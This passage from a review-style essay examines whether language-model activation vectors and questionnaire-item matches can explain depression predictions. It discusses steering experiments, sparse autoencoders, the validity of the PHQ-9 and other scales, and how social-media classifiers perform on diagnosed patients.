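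Happy moments are also an easy comparison. A text about grief, anger or a broken leg would be harder to tell apart from depression. The two highest-scoring happy moments were "Their sore throat cleared up" and "They went shopping". The vector may largely detect negative emotion. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that the main directions for depression and sentiment overlap in all five models tested. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the overlap was 0.22 to 0.33, compared with 0.04 to 0.18 for depression and political leaning.

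### Present, clinically meaningful or used

Zhu and colleagues' results on held-out texts support the claim that Gemma's activations contain information about groups of symptoms, though the mix of sources weakens the evidence. Their only test of whether the coefficients correspond to clinicians' judgement is a comparison with labels for the topic of a text. They say they have not validated the method against diagnoses or the course of anyone's illness.

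The paper doesn't test the third claim, that Gemma uses this information when it makes a prediction. Gemma made no prediction about depression in the study, so the coefficients could not be checked for faithfulness to one. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors* reads information out of activations, much like a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that probes test whether a model represents information, not whether the model uses it. For example, a probe could probably recover the number of commas in a text even if that number had no effect on the model's answers about sleep.

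Testing the third claim requires changing the activations. Researchers could ask Gemma whether a person has trouble sleeping and whether they feel guilty, then remove the somatic direction from the residual stream and ask both questions again. If only the answer about sleep changed, the direction would affect Gemma's answers in the way its name suggests.

### Experiments that change the activations

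The most common intervention is steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors, after subtracting the average across 171 emotions to remove much of what the vectors have in common. When the model chose between activities, steering with "blissful" raised an activity's preference rating by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), strengthening the idea that a person caused an event shifted the inferred emotion from sadness towards guilt.

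A direction can be easy to read from a model and still have little effect on its output when added. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues steered five models towards depressive language using the difference between two averages, the same method Zhu and colleagues used to build their depression vector. A judge model rated the steered text as more depressive than the unsteered text in only 13.7% of comparisons. A method that keeps many directions reached 48.2%, and asking the models for depressive language reached 90.6%.

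Other researchers look for symptoms with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *pSAE-chiatry* found 29 features related to suicide and 42 related to sadness in Gemma-2-2B, but none for mania or paranoia. This doesn't prove that the model lacks information about mania or paranoia. According to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), sparse autoencoder features don't consistently outperform simple linear methods in probing tasks.

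In *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder to recognise 12 symptoms of depression and mania, leaving out sleep because an AI system doesn't sleep. (They are a different team from the one that scored interviews with Llama.) Language models wrote the training sentences, and those that denied or merely analysed a symptom counted as negative examples. Steering with the "negativity bias" feature made a model choose fewer helpful actions and more aggressive and avoidant ones in simulated encounters. This shows that the feature can influence a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how the model assesses a person.

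Ravenda, Raballo and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating through the hidden embedding space*, steered a model's assessments using one vector for each of the 21 BDI-II items. They report that adding these vectors improved both the model's judgements of which Reddit posts were relevant to an item and its answers to the questionnaire on behalf of Reddit users.

They built their vector for sadness by pairing each post with a correct and an incorrect answer, then subtracting the average activations for the incorrect answers from those for the correct ones. The content of the post largely cancels out, since it appears on both sides. The resulting vector has more to do with answering correctly, or with a preference for one answer, so it isn't a direction for sadness. Irrelevant posts outnumber relevant ones by nearly eight to one in the full dataset. If the training posts had a similar imbalance,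 the vector would also push the model towards answering "not relevant".

*Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (Onysk and Huys, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a model uses symptom information. About 700 people in the UK wrote answers to open questions about their symptoms and then filled in the PHQ-9. Onysk and Huys trained a sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2-9B's activations to predict each person's nine PHQ-9 answers. For people left out of the training data, the predictions correlated with the real answers at about 0.6 or higher. The PHQ-9 answers came from the writers themselves, unlike the labels in Zhu and colleagues' study.

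Onysk and Huys then changed the activations to raise or lower the autoencoder's score for one item, and had Gemma answer that item from the person's text. Most of its answers moved in the intended direction, so symptom information in the activations can influence how the model fills in a questionnaire. The experiment doesn't show that Gemma normally relies on these directions. Testing that would require removing them. They also say that further work is needed on how specific the directions are. Raising the sleep score might also raise the mood answer, for example, if the activations mainly reflect how depressed the person seems overall.

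Their second study shows that such a score can be a poor measure of the writer's own condition. They had 553 people listen to diary entries by someone in low or high spirits and then continue the diary. The autoencoder's score for low mood was much higher for continuations of the gloomy diary, while the writers' ratings of their own mood over the past two weeks changed only slightly.

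## What a match with a questionnaire item can explain

Chen and colleagues' objection implies that a system would give a psychological explanation if it avoided all these errors and filled in a depression questionnaire exactly as the user would have, because its answers would connect the user's posts with symptoms. But whether they would depends on what the questionnaires measure, and some psychologists who study them have serious doubts about that.

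Fried, Flake and Robinaugh (2022), in *Revisiting the theoretical and methodological foundations of depression measurement*, judge a questionnaire by whether the evidence supports using its scores for a particular purpose. A scale might be good enough to show that someone has a lot of problems but not to decide whether they have depression. They have grave concerns about two of the most common uses, diagnosing people and tracking their treatment.

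### Two patients with 13 points

The PHQ-9 answers below belong to two invented patients:

| PHQ-9 item | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 0 | 3 |
| Feeling down | 3 | 0 |
| Sleep | 3 (lies awake) | 3 (sleeps too much) |
| Tiredness | 0 | 3 |
| Appetite | 2 | 0 |
| Feeling like a failure | 3 | 0 |
| Concentration | 0 | 2 |
| Slowed movement or restlessness | 0 | 2 |
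| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 13 |

Both patients have moderate depression according to the PHQ-9, and both have five of the nine DSM symptoms. Any two people with five of the nine must overlap on at least one. These two overlap only on sleep, where they have opposite problems, so they have no actual symptom in common. Fried and colleagues note that this can happen with real patients too.

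DAIC-WOZ uses scores from the PHQ-8, which omits the last item of the PHQ-9, about thoughts of death or self-harm. Without that item, patient A would drop to 11 points and patient B would stay at 13, so a model that predicted these scores perfectly would rate the patient who thinks about death as the milder case. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) calls the missing item a clinically critical indicator of severity.

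Of the 256 ways to meet at least five of the nine DSM criteria, 227 include low mood or loss of interest, as the diagnosis requires. In *Depression is not a consistent syndrome* (2015), Fried and Nesse distinguished symptoms more finely in 3,703 outpatients who were starting treatment for depression. They found 1,030 profiles, 501 of which occurred in only one patient each. The most common profile covered only 1.8% of patients, according to *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research*.

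Spiller, Duek and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations*, replied that the number of profiles matters less than how often each one occurs. They looked at PHQ-9 answers from 46,259 people with depression. *The many faces of mental disorders*, a National Elf Service commentary on the study, reports that they found 222 combinations but that the ten most common covered 55.4% of the group. The commentary calls Fried and Nesse's conclusion unwarranted and warns against confusing a questionnaire with the illness it measures.

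Some of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the questionnaires. The PHQ-9 counts lying awake and oversleeping as the same symptom, and a coarser list produces fewer profiles. But even if a few profiles are typical, nearly half of the people in Spiller and colleagues' sample had a profile outside the ten most common. A list of symptoms therefore gives a clinician information that the label "depressed" or a total score of 13 does not. In *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, Fried and Nesse also warn that two people with equal totals can differ drastically in how ill they are.

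### The same posts on another scale

The symptoms an explanation can include depend on the questionnaire. *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (Fried, 2017) compared seven common scales, including the BDI and the SDS, and found 52 different symptoms. About 40% appear in only one scale, and 12% in all seven.

Fried measured the overlap between scales with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of symptoms two scales share by the number of different symptoms they contain together. If two scales have 20 symptoms each and share 11, they contain 29 different symptoms together, so their index is 11/29 = 0.38. The average across the seven scales was 0.36.

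The BDI covers patient B's oversleeping only through a general question about sleep, and the SDS doesn't cover it at all. Even if HSNPL filled in the SDS perfectly for patient B, a clinician reading the 20 answers wouldn't find out about the oversleeping. Loneliness appears on the CES-D, a scale for screening the general population, but isn't one of the nine DSM symptoms. A post about having no friends might therefore match an item on one scale and nothing on another.

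Some experiences, such as mental pain, are missing from all the common scales. Fried and colleagues cite a survey of more than 3,000 patients, carers and health professionals in 52 countries, who often mentioned mental pain as an important feature of depression. A scale-guided system has no template for it, so the system would either miss a post about mental pain or match the post to another item, such as sadness.

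### One disorder or a network of symptoms

Adding up symptoms makes most sense if they share a cause. Measles, for example, causes characteristic spots, so the spots are evidence of measles. In *Depression scales are not unidimensional or measurement invariant*, Fried calls a total of symptoms with a shared cause reflective, because it points to an underlying disorder. A formative total only counts problems, but it can still be useful, since people with more problems are probably doing worse.

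Fried and colleagues think depression fits the measles model badly. If one disorder produced all the symptoms, the items on a scale should mostly rise and fall together. But statistical analyses of the BDI and two other scales have found one to seven dimensions, and the number varies between samples. The model does fit some cases. Fried and Nesse accept that the drug interferon can cause loss of pleasure, poor concentration, fatigue and sleep problems at the same time.

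The main alternative is that symptoms cause each other. Someone who sleeps badly is tired the next day, concentrates poorly, makes mistakes at work, feels like a failure and lies awake worrying about it. This loop can continue after the original trouble has passed. Fried, Epskamp and colleagues (2016), in *What are 'good' depression symptoms?*, apply this network view by asking how strongly each symptom is connected to the others, instead of how well it indicates a disorder.

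The two views call for different explanations. If there is one underlying disorder, an explanation should list the symptoms that point to it and rule out other causes. A parent who is awake all night with a newborn would truthfully report bad sleep on a questionnaire, and a system that matches posts to items would count this as a symptom of depression, but a clinician might not.

If symptoms form a network, the explanation also has to show how they are connected. Suppose two people rate their trouble sleeping on four nights, and their tiredness on the day after each one, from 0 to 3:

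| | Night 1 | Night 2 | Night 3 | Night 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person C, trouble sleeping | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Person C, tiredness the next day | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Person D, trouble sleeping | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Person D, tiredness the next day | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A questionnaire covering the whole period would give the same result for C and D. But C is tired only after bad nights, while D's tiredness has no connection with sleep. Better sleep might help C a lot but do little for D's tiredness. Even C's pattern doesn't prove that one symptom causes the other, because late shifts could cause both the bad nights and the tiredness.

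*Measurement targets for network constructs in psychopathology* distinguishes a network's structure (the connections between symptoms) from its current state. A completed questionnaire gives at most the current state. Fried and colleagues suggest finding the connections by using smartphone apps to question people several times a day. Dated posts might also help, but people post irregularly and don't mention every symptom each time. Fried and colleagues offer the network view as an example of a theory that could guide measurement, without claiming it is the right one.

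### Naming a symptom and explaining it

If a classifier correctly matches the post "Insomnia again, fourth night this week" with a sleep item, a clinician can tell from the match that the writer is sleeping badly, but not why. The cause could be a baby, a new medicine, grief or a noisy neighbour.

Saying that someone has insomnia because they are depressed may not explain much. If a clinician uses the insomnia to reach the diagnosis and then uses the diagnosis to explain the insomnia, the reasoning is circular. Fried (2026), in *Mental Disorders as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, compares this with saying that an animal has a long neck because it is a giraffe, when people call it a giraffe partly because of its neck. On this view, a diagnosis summarises someone's problems and itself needs explaining.

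Doctors can test for the measles virus without looking at the spots, but Fried and colleagues report that researchers have found no biomarker for depression that is good enough for clinical use. Depression differs in this way from measles, which someone who believes in a single underlying disorder could cite as a disease that does explain its symptoms.

Treatment can also cause symptoms. Fried points out that people with a depression diagnosis may lose their libido because they take antidepressants. An item-level report for such a person could correctly list depressed mood and loss of interest in sex, but a reader could easily conclude that the illness caused both.

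A correct match with a questionnaire item describes the person's psychological state but doesn't explain it. The match explains the classifier's prediction only if it helped produce that prediction.

### Classifiers tested on diagnosed patients

Researchers can also ask whether a classifier trained on social media labels recognises patients at all. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, ran such a test for schizophrenia, not depression. They trained three models on Twitter users whom earlier studies would have counted as ill, and a fourth on patients with a clinical diagnosis. They then tested all four on 20 other patients and 9 healthy controls. These are the AUC scores, where 0.5 is random guessing:

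| People counted as ill in training | Cross-validation | Diagnosed patients |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of a schizophrenia support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Users who disclosed a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Users whose disclosure psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Patients | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The self-disclosure model, whose labels resemble those in the Shen dataset, had the best score when each model was tested on its own kind of data, but it did worst on patients. It flagged 12 of the 20 patients and 7 of the 9 healthy controls.

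With only 29 people, random guessing would produce an AUC between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of tests. The self-disclosure model's score of 0.38 falls within that range, so it is no evidence that the model does worse than chance, but it gives no sign that the model works on patients either.

The comparison also favours the patient model. The other three models were trained on Twitter posts, while 99% of the posts from patients and their controls came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues combined the platforms because the language on them was similar (cosine similarity of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for controls). Yet they treat a similarity of 0.907 between the followers' posts and the patients' posts as evidence that the two groups differ. The calculations used different sets of words, but 0.84 is still weak support for treating the platforms as equivalent.

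The individual errors are easier to interpret. The model trained on followers flagged a healthy person who had written "are you bad for my mental health". The model trained on genuine disclosures missed a patient who posted mainly about travel and hobbies. Ernala and colleagues conclude that the models had learned how people talk when they are open about schizophrenia or seek support online, which the patients in their study rarely did. Better symptom matching might prevent the first error, but it couldn't find symptoms in posts about travel and hobbies.

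Later work on depression points to similar problems. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025), a review, finds that models trained on Reddit often do worse on Twitter or clinical text. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) cites a systematic review in which 73 of 131 performance estimates came from DAIC-WOZ or related data, and warns that people easily mistake high scores on one such dataset for a solved problem. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation* notes that interviews and clinical notes exist only for people whom somebody is already assessing, and an automatic estimate is least useful for them.

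Diagnosed patients are a good test only if their diagnoses are reliable. Fried and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.62 for depression when two clinicians hold separate structured interviews. The kappa was 0.28 in the DSM-5 field trials, which imitated ordinary practice. Fried and colleagues simulated what a kappa of 0.28 would mean for 30 people with depression. Both clinicians recognised it in 13 people, they disagreed about 12, and both missed it in 5. Ernala and colleagues used structured interviews for their patients, so their labels are probably more reliable than most.

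### Checking an item with the patient

Item-level reports still have some use despite these problems. Clinicians already use the questionnaires, so they can read the reports without learning new terms. Fried and colleagues themselves suggest that individual symptoms, such as insomnia, may be more valid and reliable to study than total scores or diagnoses.

A clinician can also check an item by asking the patient about it. If a report lists insomnia and quotes the post about the fourth night, the clinician can ask whether the insomnia is continuing and what keeps the patient awake. The patient might mention the baby or the neighbour, which no questionnaire item would have revealed. The clinician can't ask the patient a comparable question about an attention weight of 0.2 or the mapping LEVEL IS IMPORTANCE.

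The conversation may go wrong if the clinician trusts the report too much. A clinician who has just read "insomnia" may look harder for evidence of it than for evidence against it. Fried and colleagues list this kind of confirmation bias among the likely reasons clinicians' ratings differ from patients' own.

Studies that ask clinicians what they want from these explanations are hard to find. Ernala and colleagues ask how clinicians could trust such predictions without details of how the models work and where they are biased, but they didn't survey anyone.

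The closest evidence comes from *DepressLLM* (2025), in which two psychiatrists reviewed cases where a language model's prediction disagreed with the participant's PHQ-9 score. Two participants scored 5 and 6, high enough to count as depressed, but the model predicted 0 for both. Both psychiatrists agreed with the model's predictions and thought the scores probably reflected symptoms unrelated to mood. In another case, they suspected that the participant had underreported symptoms on the PHQ-9 out of resignation, citing the remark "Isn't everyone like this?"

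The psychiatrists seem to have judged from the same text as the model, so their agreement doesn't show that the questionnaire was wrong. Their complaints better indicate what they would want to see. In one case, they criticised the model for giving too much weight to past events, and in another, for not pointing out that the text contained too little information to assess the person's mood.
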